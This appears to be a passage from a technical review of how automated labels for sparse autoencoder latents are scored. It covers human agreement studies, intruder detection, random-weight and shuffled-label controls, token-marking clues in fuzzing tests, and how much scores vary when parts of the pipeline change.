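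In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared human and automated predictions for a training method meant to reduce feature splitting and absorption. Three annotators from their university repeated the automated procedure on 30 latents. For each latent, they read the same activating examples as the explainer, wrote their own label and predicted which of 15 new snippets would activate the latent. On average, 97.3 per cent of an annotator's predictions matched those of GPT-5 mini, the automated scorer, so about 12 out of 450 differed.

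This is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the snippets were easy. In the example Jin and colleagues print, the label is about round or circular shapes, and nine of the 15 snippets contain neither "round" nor "circular". One of these is about a customer who changes their mind about a transaction. The correlation between human and automated scores for the 30 latents was lower, averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. Most scores were probably close to the maximum, and a single different prediction moves a latent's score by almost seven percentage points, so small disagreements can change the ranking considerably.

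The annotators must also have made many of the same mistakes as the model. GPT-5 mini's predictions were right about 92 per cent of the time on average across the two kinds of SAE in the study. If the 30 latents were typical, it got about 35 of the 450 predictions wrong. Each annotator disagreed with it on only about 12, so each must have made at least about 23 of the same errors. Two predictors with 92 per cent accuracy and independent errors would have agreed only about 85 per cent of the time. High agreement with people therefore doesn't make the scores a good measure of what a latent does.

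Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, studied a different kind of description more carefully. Their agent describes what activates a latent, what the latent does to the model's output and how the two are connected. Two researchers with experience of SAEs rated 40 latents from 1 to 5, without seeing the automated scores or each other's ratings. The automated score for the connection had Spearman correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with their ratings, close to the 0.87 between the researchers themselves. The two researchers agreed less often on the kind of connection. When deciding whether the input and output expressed the same concept, different but related concepts, or unrelated ones, they chose the same answer for 70 per cent of the latents.

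These correlations may be higher than they would be for randomly chosen latents, because Liu and colleagues deliberately included low, middle and high automated scores, and wide differences in quality are easier to agree on. When GPT-5.6 Sol re-scored descriptions from a broader set of 250 latents, its scores for the connection correlated at only 0.65 with the original ones. The researchers also rated how well the description of the activating text, the part closest to an ordinary label, fitted. However, the paper reports agreement only for the connection, so it doesn't provide direct evidence that people agree with automated scores of ordinary labels.

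*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) tests whether a model can replace a human judge. For each of 100 latents, three graduate students and a model chose which of three sets of text matched the latent's description. For each student, the test compared the model's agreement with the other two students to that student's own agreement with them, with an allowance of 0.15 in the model's favour. The model passed all three comparisons. Because of the allowance, it could have passed while doing somewhat worse than a student, so the result supports using the model where some loss of agreement is acceptable.

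### Intruder detection

All these studies evaluate a latent through a label, so a bad score may be due to a poor label rather than the latent itself. Paulo and Belrose instead test interpretability without labels. They count a latent as interpretable if a person who has seen a few of its activating examples can tell activating examples from non-activating ones, so its meaning doesn't need to fit into a short phrase.

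Their main test is intruder detection, adapted from a 2009 method for evaluating topic models in which people had to find the word that didn't belong in a group. The rater sees five snippets of 32 tokens. Four activate the latent and come from the same activation decile. The fifth, the intruder, activates other latents but not this one. Double angle brackets mark the active tokens in the first four and a similar number of randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. The rater picks the intruder, and the latent's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the deciles. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

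Paulo and Belrose acted as the human raters themselves, on 105 latents from four SAEs for SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent of the time for the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80 per cent for about a third of the latents and below 30 per cent for one in seven. If a rater either sees the pattern or guesses at random, an accuracy of 64 per cent means seeing the pattern in about 55 per cent of the tests.

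This result is more favourable than those of Kim and colleagues and of Meng and colleagues, who found far more latents without a clear pattern. The models and SAEs differ, but intruder detection is also an easier test to pass. The intruder is usually about something quite different, so a rater can often find it without knowing exactly what the latent responds to. For the latent that fires on "stop" in "don't stop", for example, the rater only has to notice that four snippets contain "stop" and one doesn't. The random markings may also reveal the intruder, for instance if the marked tokens in four snippets are all nouns and those in the fifth are "of" and half a word.

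Claude 3.5 Sonnet took the same test, and its scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.83 with human scores. People usually found the latents more readable than Claude did, which Paulo and Belrose take as a sign that Claude wasn't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. Another possible reason is that people remember earlier tests of the same latent, while Claude doesn't. Paulo and Belrose shuffled the latents to reduce this advantage but couldn't remove it.

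On a subset of 56 latents, the Pearson correlation with human accuracy was between 0.76 and 0.83 for four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of only 0.52, and its accuracy of 27 per cent was barely above chance. The stronger models mostly agreed with one another slightly more than with the person. This may be due to noise in the person's scores rather than a way of reading text that models share and people lack, because the person saw only 10 to 20 tests per latent, against 100 for each model. With 15 tests, the measured accuracy for a latent with a true accuracy of 64 per cent has a standard error of 12 percentage points.

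To check human agreement, two raters each did three to five tests on each of 40 latents. Their scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 and 0.69 with theirs. The 0.87 is hard to interpret without knowing whether both raters saw the same snippets. With four tests, a latent can only score 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, so two equally skilled raters who saw different snippets would often get different scores by chance. Such a high correlation would be much easier to reach if they saw the same snippets. It would then show that people read a given set of snippets similarly, but not that another sample from the same latents would produce similar scores.

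Paulo and Belrose also used the test to study how a latent's meaning changes with activation strength. In this version, all five snippets activate the latent, but the intruder comes from a different decile of activation strength. If a latent detected just one concept, the deciles would look alike and accuracy would stay near 20 per cent, the rate for guessing. With four snippets from the highest decile and an intruder from the lowest, Llama 70B picked the intruder 51 per cent of the time, so weak activations often look different from strong ones. With four weak snippets and a strong intruder, it did so only about 13 per cent of the time. Perhaps the weak snippets had so little in common that one of them usually looked like the odd one out. These results rule out the idea that most of the latents represent a single concept that is either present or absent.

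### Example embedding scoring

Intruder detection needs a strong language model or a patient person. Paulo and Belrose therefore propose a cheaper test, example embedding scoring, which uses a model with 400 million parameters to turn snippets into vectors. The embedding score described earlier compares snippets with a label. This one compares them with other snippets. For an activating snippet $q^+$, one computes

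$$\Delta^+=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_i \cos(q^+,e_i^+)-\sum_i \cos(q^+,e_i^-)\right)$$

where the $e_i^+$ are other activating snippets from the same decile, the $e_i^-$ are non-activating ones, and $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of their vectors. A positive value means that the snippet is closer to its own group. The same calculation for a non-activating snippet gives $\Delta^-$, and the latent's score is an AUROC based on many such comparisons.

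Scores from an ordinary embedding model had a correlation of only 0.42 with human accuracy on the intruder test, probably because the model couldn't process the markings around active tokens properly. Paulo and Belrose fine-tuned the embedding model on about 300 latents from another model, and the correlation rose to 0.78, close to the 0.75 for a language model's intruder scores in the same comparison. If this holds for other models, one could screen a whole dictionary for unreadable latents before labelling any of them. However, the latents used for fine-tuning all had fuzzing and detection scores above 0.7, which means the usual pipeline already handled them well. The embedding model may be less reliable for latents that are readable but hard to label.

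In the same comparison, the label-based fuzzing score had a correlation of 0.77 with human intruder accuracy, while detection, which is also label-based, had a correlation of 0.48. This supports the idea that a fuzzing score depends largely on how readable the latent is, not just on the wording of its label. Fuzzing, intruder detection and example embedding scoring also all use marked tokens, some of them marked at random, while detection uses none. A person and a fuzzing scorer may therefore agree partly because both can spot random markings.

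### When people and models see the same snippets

Agreement between a person and a model is most convincing when they judge independently. In these studies they usually don't judge independently, because both rely on the same selection of activating examples. Jin and colleagues' annotators, for instance, wrote their labels from exactly the examples the explainer had seen. If the selection is unrepresentative, a careful person and a good model will make the same mistake, and their agreement will make the wrong label look correct. For example, someone who read only the strongest activating examples of the latent that fires on "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy" would probably write the same narrow label about buffers as the explainer did.

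Liu and colleagues found a clearer case in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Neuronpedia had 45 activating examples for one latent, most of them centred on the English word "the". The researchers also fed the model almost every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and found 22 that activated the latent, none of which appeared in the 45 examples. They included "inthe", the Italian words "nel", "nella" and "nei", which all mean "in the", and related forms in French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew. The researchers then tested a label about the Italian words on new sentences. Every sentence that fitted the label activated the latent, and no similar sentence outside its scope did. A person and a model given only the 45 stored examples would probably have agreed on a label about "the", with no reason to think of Italian.

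Another latent in an earlier layer responded most strongly to the PHP keyword "endforeach", which was also missing from its stored examples. The keyword may well occur somewhere in the underlying corpus, but raters can only judge the examples they see, so adding more raters wouldn't reveal the omission.

Testing single tokens can also miss what a latent responds to. A third latent didn't respond to any token on its own, but when Liu and colleagues put "Despite" in front, it fired on 39 of them, including "soundness" and "flawless". To make human checks more independent, researchers could give people a fresh sample of activating examples, or let them write their own sentences and see whether the latent fires. Neither would guarantee a representative sample, but either could let a person discover that the model's label is wrong.

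## Control tests with random models, shuffled labels and unread labels

People and models can agree on a score that doesn't measure what it should. Researchers can check for this with a control test, removing what the score should measure and scoring again. If the score stays high, the original high score was weak evidence of that thing. For example, researchers can randomize the language model's weights to test whether label scores reflect anything the model has learned, or shuffle the labels among latents to test whether the scores depend on the labels at all.

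*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats such a control as a hypothesis test. The title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon. To run the test, one applies the same method to $B$ randomised models and computes

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of randomised models that score at least as high as the real one}}{1+B}$$

Adding 1 to both the numerator and denominator of the p-value keeps the false positive rate at or below the chosen level. With 19 randomised models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. The studies below use far fewer random models and mostly compare average scores.

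### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model.

| Version | Difference from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Trained | None |
| Initial | The weights from before training |
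| Re-randomised | Random numbers with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, same embeddings | As above, but with the trained vectors for each token |
| Noise input | Trained weights, but a new random vector for every token each time it occurs |

In the noise-input version, even the same word looks different every time, so a latent has nothing consistent to respond to.

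For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and scored the labels by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise-input version scored close to chance. Detection gave similar results. The scores overlapped less in small models, where the randomised versions scored relatively low. The small-model result fits an earlier one from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

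An SAE can also have problems that its label scores don't reflect. Heap and colleagues trained an SAE with a very small dictionary and only four active latents per token. It was clearly worse than the standard SAEs at reconstructing activations, but its label scores were similar. Scores did fall sharply in the later layers for a more severe failure, an SAE trained on only a million tokens.

### Why latents in a random network can be readable

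Many latents in a random network respond to a single token. Heap and colleagues' examples include latents for "trainers", "papers", "small" and "tasks". A random network can have such latents because it starts from a different vector for each token, and its random layers don't erase the differences. These latents are the easiest to label, because a scorer only has to look for one word.

Commenters raised this objection in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, a forum thread about the paper's first version. One quoted Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 had found the same kind of latent in their random one-layer model, for tokens such as "span" and "file", but could not make much sense of the model's other latents. Another commenter blamed the result on how researchers evaluate SAEs and predicted that latents from real models would turn out much better.

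Heap and colleagues had expected a difference of this kind, and they measured it with entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its top-activating examples. The entropy is 0 if the latent fires only on "papers" and 3 bits if its activation is spread evenly over eight tokens. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the randomised models, it was lower and did not rise in this way.

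In the randomised models, latents that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to have worse label scores, but the trained model had some latents that fired on many different tokens and still scored high. Most SAE researchers hope to find latents of this kind, and an average score doesn't show whether a dictionary has any.

Single-token latents are only part of the explanation, because their labels are not always good. For one latent in a random network, all three printed examples contain "Stark" (Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark), but the label describes people or entities with authority over something. The explainer seems to have given a label based on meaning to a latent that responds to a string of letters.

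Heap and colleagues suggest two ways in which sparse structure could arise without training. One is that the text already has this structure and the network preserves it. Suppose an activation vector is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list of concepts, mostly zero, and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are active, so an SAE may still be able to find them.

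The other possibility is that random networks add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word vectors or pure noise through a small random network, SAEs could reconstruct the output more sparsely than the input. They leave open which explanation matters more in a full language model. The result may also depend on the kind of data. They cite earlier work on chess, in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Unlike most concepts in language, a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

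Some labels from random networks can be accurate. If a latent fires on "papers", that label describes it correctly even if the network is untrained. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) makes a similar point about methods that show which inputs a classifier relies on. Some inputs are irrelevant both before and after randomisation, so a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

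A high score can therefore show that a label predicts where a latent fires, but not that the latent reflects something the model has learned. Predicting where a latent fires may be enough for searching a collection of texts, but someone studying how the model works needs to know that the latent reflects something learned. Heap and colleagues don't claim, however, that SAEs learn nothing more from trained models than from random ones.

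### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used three baselines:

- The frozen decoder has random directions that never change, but its encoder can learn when each latent fires.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts from random directions, and each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
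- The frozen encoder has random encoder weights, so training can change only each latent's threshold and its decoder direction.

The SAEs were trained on Gemma 2 2B and had 73,728 latents each. For 200 latents per SAE, GPT-4o mini wrote a label from up to 15 top-activating examples, then tried to use the label to tell 50 activating snippets from 50 random ones. Its accuracy averaged 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the SAE with the soft-frozen decoder, though the paper's summary gives the second figure as 0.87. Some latents in the soft-frozen SAE had quite abstract labels, such as expressions of future events and deadlines.

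Both decoder baselines could score well because the score depends only on where a latent fires, which is determined by the encoder, and their encoders were trained. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant control for label scores, and it did much worse. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5.

The soft-frozen directions are also less random than their name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent can exactly match a given concept's direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to almost any other direction, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A latent could therefore learn a good deal about a concept without breaking the constraint.

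Korznikov and colleagues also conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs on other measures. For finding known concepts with a single latent, the best baseline (the frozen decoder) scored 0.69 and the trained SAE 0.72. For editing facts, the best baseline (the soft-frozen decoder) scored 0.73 and the trained SAE 0.72. In tests with three random seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for finding concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The label scores come from single runs, so it isn't clear whether the gap of 0.02 or 0.03 would appear again in repeated runs.

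They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. For any new design, they recommend training all three baselines on the same data with several seeds and looking at the gap on each measure separately. This is good advice, since a score of 0.90 means more if the best baseline gets 0.6 than if it gets 0.88.

Random SAEs fail some tests, including one in which Paulo and colleagues changed the activations of latents and checked whether the labels explained the effect on the model's output. The effects were uninterpretable for latents from a random SAE, even in late layers, where trained latents had more explainable effects.

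Retraining an SAE can also reveal which latents depend on chance. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their random seeds. They called a latent stable if at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs had one with a similar direction, and unstable if at most 5 per cent did. Stable latents had higher detection scores, so these scores partly indicate which latents are reproducible. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of labels for stable ones.

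### Shuffled labels

Researchers can test whether a score depends on the label by giving the scorer a label from another latent. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, random labels did hardly better than guessing. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found the same for detection on 50 GPT-2 latents, where the score fell from 0.80 with the real labels to 0.50 with shuffled ones.

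These results show that the scores depend at least partly on the labels. But this is a weak test, because a shuffled label usually describes something completely different. For the latent that fires on "stop" only in phrases like "don't stop", the label "the word stop" is too broad, but it would still score much higher than a label about Arabic script.

Shuffling the labels also can't show how much other clues help the scorer. A scorer given English text and a label about Arabic script will probably answer no every time, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. It might still use other clues when the label is plausible.

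### How marked tokens give away the answer

Chen looked for such clues in how software builds the test items. For fuzzing, where the scorer judges marked tokens, Chen wrote simple rules that use only the positions of the marks, not the label or the text. If such a rule scores as well as a language model, the model's score alone doesn't show that the label is good. Comparing pipeline settings wouldn't reveal this problem if they all produced the same clues.

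The main test used fuzzing results that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random latents from a GPT-2 SAE. Each test had 20 activating snippets and five non-activating ones. The software marks them differently:

1. In an activating snippet, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30 per cent of the snippet's maximum.
2. It counts all tokens with any activation in the activating snippets, takes the average per snippet and rounds up. Call this number $n$.
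3. In each non-activating snippet, it marks $n$ tokens at random positions.

Suppose three tokens in each activating snippet have activations of 10, 2 and 1. Only the first gets a mark, because the others are below 3. But all three count towards $n$, so each non-activating snippet gets three marks. On average, the non-activating snippets had 3.6 marks and the activating ones had 1.9.

Someone who knows $n$ can therefore answer yes whenever the number of marks differs from $n$. This counting rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models that Neuronpedia used as scorers. The rule has an unfair advantage, though, because the software computes $n$ from the true activations and doesn't give it to the scorer.

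Chen therefore also tried rules that don't need $n$. One is to answer yes if a snippet has fewer marks than the most-marked snippet in the test. Another is to answer yes if the snippet's marks form one unbroken span. The table shows the balanced accuracy of each rule, including on 12 latents from a Gemma 2 SAE.

| Scorer or rule | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stored language-model scorers | 0.838 | 0.794 |
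| Number of marks differs from $n$ | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Fewer marks than the largest number | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Marks form one span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.552 |

After seeing the data, Chen devised the two rules that don't need $n$, then tested them unchanged on 500 other GPT-2 latents. The rules scored 0.902 and 0.913, against 0.844 for the stored scorers. On the small Gemma sample, the first rule's advantage over the scorers could easily be due to chance, and the second rule did worse than the scorers.

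The centre rule works on GPT-2 because Neuronpedia cuts most activating snippets so that the strongest activation is on the ninth of 17 tokens. The random positions in non-activating snippets also repeat, because the software resets its random seed each time. With properly random positions, the rule would score 0.880. The rule is of little use on Gemma, where the snippets are longer and the strongest activation can be anywhere.

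Neuronpedia stored the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks. A fixed version of the scoring code reproduced the stored order of the snippets in all 2,030 tests, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right.

The problem also affects the current version of EleutherAI's pipeline, where the same position always has a mark in non-activating snippets but in only 4.3 per cent of activating ones. A rule based on that position scored 0.978 on items that Chen built with a copy of the pipeline's method. Detection avoids all these clues because it shows the snippets without marks.

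Chen also derives an upper limit for any rule that uses only the marks:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12(1+TV)$$

Here $TV$ is the total variation distance between the marks in activating and non-activating snippets. It is 0 if every pattern of marks is equally common in both groups and 1 if the groups share no pattern. If software gave both groups the same mix of patterns, no such rule could do better than 0.5 on average.

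### Clues in simulation tests

In simulation, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the position of the strongest activation can help it do this without the label. On the GPT-2 snippets, ignoring the labels and predicting 1 for the centre token and 0 for all others gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. Llama 3.1 8B, using the labels, reached 0.386 on snippets from a smaller set of these latents.

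OpenAI's tests for neurons have another weakness. They combine top-activating and random passages, so a scorer can get credit just for knowing which passages are active. Chen splits the correlation into two parts:

$$r=\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w+\eta\hat\eta\;r_b$$

The first part concerns finding the right tokens within a passage, and $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average. The second part concerns telling active passages from inactive ones, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages. $\eta$ and $\hat\eta$ measure how much of the variation in the true and predicted activations, respectively, is between passages.

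A prediction that gives every token its passage's true average scores exactly $\eta$. Across 400 neurons, this averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's predictions averaged 0.160. Predicting 1 for the first five passages in OpenAI's files, which are the top-activating ones, also beat GPT-4, with a score of 0.227, though GPT-4 never saw that order and can't have used it. A good label should help a scorer tell which passages are active, so it is fair to give credit for this. But a scorer could get this credit without finding a single active token, so Chen recommends reporting the within-passage part of the score separately.

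### Whether scorers use the clues

A clue in the data inflates a score only if the scorer uses it. Chen found no evidence that the stored scorers counted marks. If they had, they should have rejected more of the activating snippets with exactly $n$ marks, but neither Gemini 2.0 Flash nor Llama 3.1 70B did.

Gemini may have used the centre clue, since it accepted activating snippets 24 percentage points less often when the centre token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate on these snippets fell by only 4 points, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that Gemini's drop wasn't simply because the snippets were harder to judge.

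In the most direct test, Chen removed the clues by giving each non-activating snippet the marks of an activating one. The counting and centre rules then fell to about 0.5. Chen also reran Llama 3.1 70B, which had scored 0.861 with the original marks, and its score changed by only 0.001. Another scorer, Gemma 3 27B, improved by 0.028. Llama's fuzzing scores therefore didn't depend on clues in the marks, although a different scorer's might.

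Chen trained a small model to predict activations on the GPT-2 snippets, and it reached a correlation of 0.526 on new latents. The same model trained without labels reached 0.438, or 83 per cent of that. A small scorer trained on such data may therefore get much of its correlation without using the labels.

### A reporting rule and a test on natural text

Chen proposes that researchers report every score next to that of the best rule that doesn't use the label, on the same test items. Let $S(e)$ be the scorer's result with the real label, $S(\tilde e)$ its result with a shuffled one, and $S_G$ the result of the best rule. The score counts as evidence about the label only if

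$$S(e)>S_G\quad\text{and}\quad S(\tilde e)\le S_G$$

By this standard, the stored GPT-2 scores are not evidence, since 0.838 is below 0.969. The rule is strict, because a scorer can fail it without having used any clue. Llama's score with the original marks fails, but its almost identical score with matched marks easily meets the first condition. Fixing the test items therefore makes more sense than dismissing every score that fails.

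To fix these problems for simulation, Chen cut 64-token passages from web text so that the strongest activation could be anywhere, and added random passages. On these new passages, predicting activity at the centre gave a correlation of only 0.003. Chen also included the special token that GPT-2's SAE needs at the start of a text. Without it, activations recomputed on Neuronpedia's snippets barely correlated with the stored ones.

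The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the true activations when it used real labels, and 0.013 when it used shuffled labels. The real label did better for 46 of the 49 latents. Most of the correlation came from finding the right tokens within passages. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 0.194 for real labels and 0.019 for shuffled labels. So the labels help predict activations on ordinary text, though 49 latents from one SAE are a small sample.

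Jev had scored higher on Neuronpedia's snippets, with an average of 0.478. The difference was due to the length of the text rather than the centre clue. In a separate experiment, shortening passages from 64 to 17 tokens raised the score by 0.084, while centring them made almost no difference.

Chen didn't find that the clues had made published rankings wrong. Jev's scores for the 49 latents on the two kinds of text had a Spearman correlation of 0.73, so latents that scored well on one tended to score well on the other. But the test may not be sensitive enough to rule out a problem. When Chen added a centre clue to some of the passages, Jev's scores rose but the ranking hardly changed, and the test detected no harm in 200 attempts. It is still unknown whether the test would detect a clue that did change the ranking.

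## How much scores change when only the pipeline changes

A labelling score should stay about the same when someone repeats the test with other snippets or rewords the label. Chen found fair agreement between scores on two kinds of text, but tested only 49 latents and one scoring method. In a broader test, Van der Ben and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline at a time, rescored the same latents, and compared the effect with that of switching to a different SAE design. If the pipeline matters more than the design, a score from one paper is of little use for judging an SAE in another.

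The study covers two models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss multilingual model Apertus-8B, with about 250 latents per experiment. In the standard set-up, Gemini Flash labels each latent from the ten examples that activate it most strongly in the Pile, the text collection used to train both SAEs, then scores the label by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity.

| What changed | Versions compared |
|---|---|
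| Corpus | The Pile, C4 (web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
| Draw | Five random samples of ten from the latent's 100 strongest examples |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | The original label and three paraphrases |
| SAE design | BatchTopK, Matryoshka (nested dictionaries), standard ReLU |

A new corpus or draw changes both the label and the snippets behind it. A new explainer or wording changes only the label.

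### The intraclass correlation

The main measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation (ICC):

$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance between repeated scores of the same latent. Suppose someone scores five latents, then scores them again, with two possible outcomes:

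| Latent | First run | Second run, consistent | Second run, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| E | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The ICC is 0.92 for the consistent rerun and 0.01 for the inconsistent one, although the average is the same in every run. Someone keeping the two best latents would choose D and E after the first run but A and C after the inconsistent rerun.

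Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and anything below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when scores for the same latent differ more than scores for different latents. The ICC also drops if a pipeline change raises every latent's score by the same amount, even though the ranking stays the same. It is also low when the latents' scores hardly differ from one another, because even small errors are then large by comparison.

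### Which changes matter

The table gives the ICC for each change, first for Pythia-160M and then for Apertus-8B.

| Change | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

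Rewording a label makes little difference to simulation and detection scores. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have inflated agreement. But when GPT-4o mini wrote them, the ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection.

Drawing new snippets changes the scores far more, even though all the snippets come from the same latent's 100 strongest examples. The snippets seem to affect the scores more than the labels do. For one Pythia latent, all five draws led to nearly the same label, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. Its detection score was 0.65 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Checking that two runs produce similar labels therefore doesn't replace checking their scores.

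Some of this instability looks like an artifact of the experiment. On Pythia, the average simulation scores for the five draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12. With more than 200 latents, averages from independent samples should differ by only a few hundredths. The averages on Apertus, a different model, were nearly the same, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, and the purity averages also moved together. Something about each draw must therefore have affected all latents at once. A shared random seed may have picked the same ten positions from every latent's list of 100. Shifts this large would have limited the ICC for simulation on Pythia to about 0.5 even if every draw had ranked the latents identically.

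The simulation test is also unusual in prompting for one activation per text, whereas ordinary simulation needs one per token. If the correlation is computed from only ten texts, its standard error is about 0.33 for a label with no predictive value. The near-zero ICC is therefore weak evidence about token-by-token simulation.

Low agreement between corpora is harder to interpret, because a latent may do different things in different kinds of text. One Pythia latent got a label about bacteria on the Pile and a label about computer viruses on GitHub code, and both could be right. Van der Ben and colleagues reply that simulation rankings disagreed even between the Pile and C4, which they regard as similar web text. But the figure they cite for this pair is the one their table gives for all four corpora together on Pythia, so it doesn't measure agreement between the Pile and C4 alone.

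The study tests whether scores are consistent, not whether labels are correct. One Apertus latent had a detection score of 0.60 or 0.65 on each of four datasets, even though its labels were unrelated: headings on the Pile, physical properties on C4, attributed statements on Wikipedia and assembly code on GitHub.

### Pipeline choices compared with SAE design

Van der Ben and colleagues compare the sources of variation by modelling a score as an overall average plus a random effect for each source, such as the latent, the corpus or the draw, and estimating the variance of each effect. The table shows the percentage of variance from each source for Pythia and Apertus, excluding the variance between latents.

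| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

SAE design explains at most 3 per cent of this variance, except for detection scores on Apertus, where the figure is 15 per cent in the paper's table and 11 per cent in its main text. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the pipeline matters more than SAE design for every score on both models.

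That conclusion compares the combined effect of four pipeline choices with the effect of one. It also depends on the versions compared, since moving from Wikipedia to source code is a drastic change. For detection on Apertus, design mattered more than either the explainer or the wording. The percentages are approximate because the experiments didn't cover every combination of choices.

Comparing the SAE designs directly gives similar results. On Pythia, the largest gap was in simulation, where the standard SAE averaged 0.76 and the Matryoshka SAE 0.60, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. The same two SAEs scored almost equally on fuzzing. On Apertus, BatchTopK averaged 0.70 on detection and Matryoshka 0.62. Although van der Ben and colleagues describe all the Apertus gaps as small, these averages imply a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is not small. But two tests of the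 same BatchTopK SAE differed by just as much. It averaged 0.62 in the explainer experiment, which used the same corpus, explainer and scorer but a separate random selection of latents.

Large score differences are safer to compare across pipelines than small ones. In the experiments by Paulo and colleagues, enlarging a Gemma 2 dictionary from 16,000 to 131,000 latents raised the median fuzzing score from 0.73 to 0.76. Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as the scorer lowered the score by 0.06, twice the gain from the larger dictionary, so comparing dictionary sizes across papers that used different scorers would be unreliable. But SAE latents in Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.81 and neurons at most 0.55, a much larger gap than the one between scorers.

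Van der Ben and colleagues used the same scorer throughout. Jin and colleagues switched from GPT-5 mini to GPT-5, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. Switching between two related, capable scorers may therefore reduce reliability less than drawing new snippets does, although a correlation, unlike the ICC, is not lowered when one scorer gives consistently higher scores.

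### Stable averages and unstable rankings

Errors that push some latents up and others down largely cancel in an average. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one Gemma 2 SAE five times, with a new random seed and a new sample of 1,000 latents each time. The average label score was 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. By Chanin's calculation, two SAEs tested once each need to differ by 0.016 before the gap means anything:

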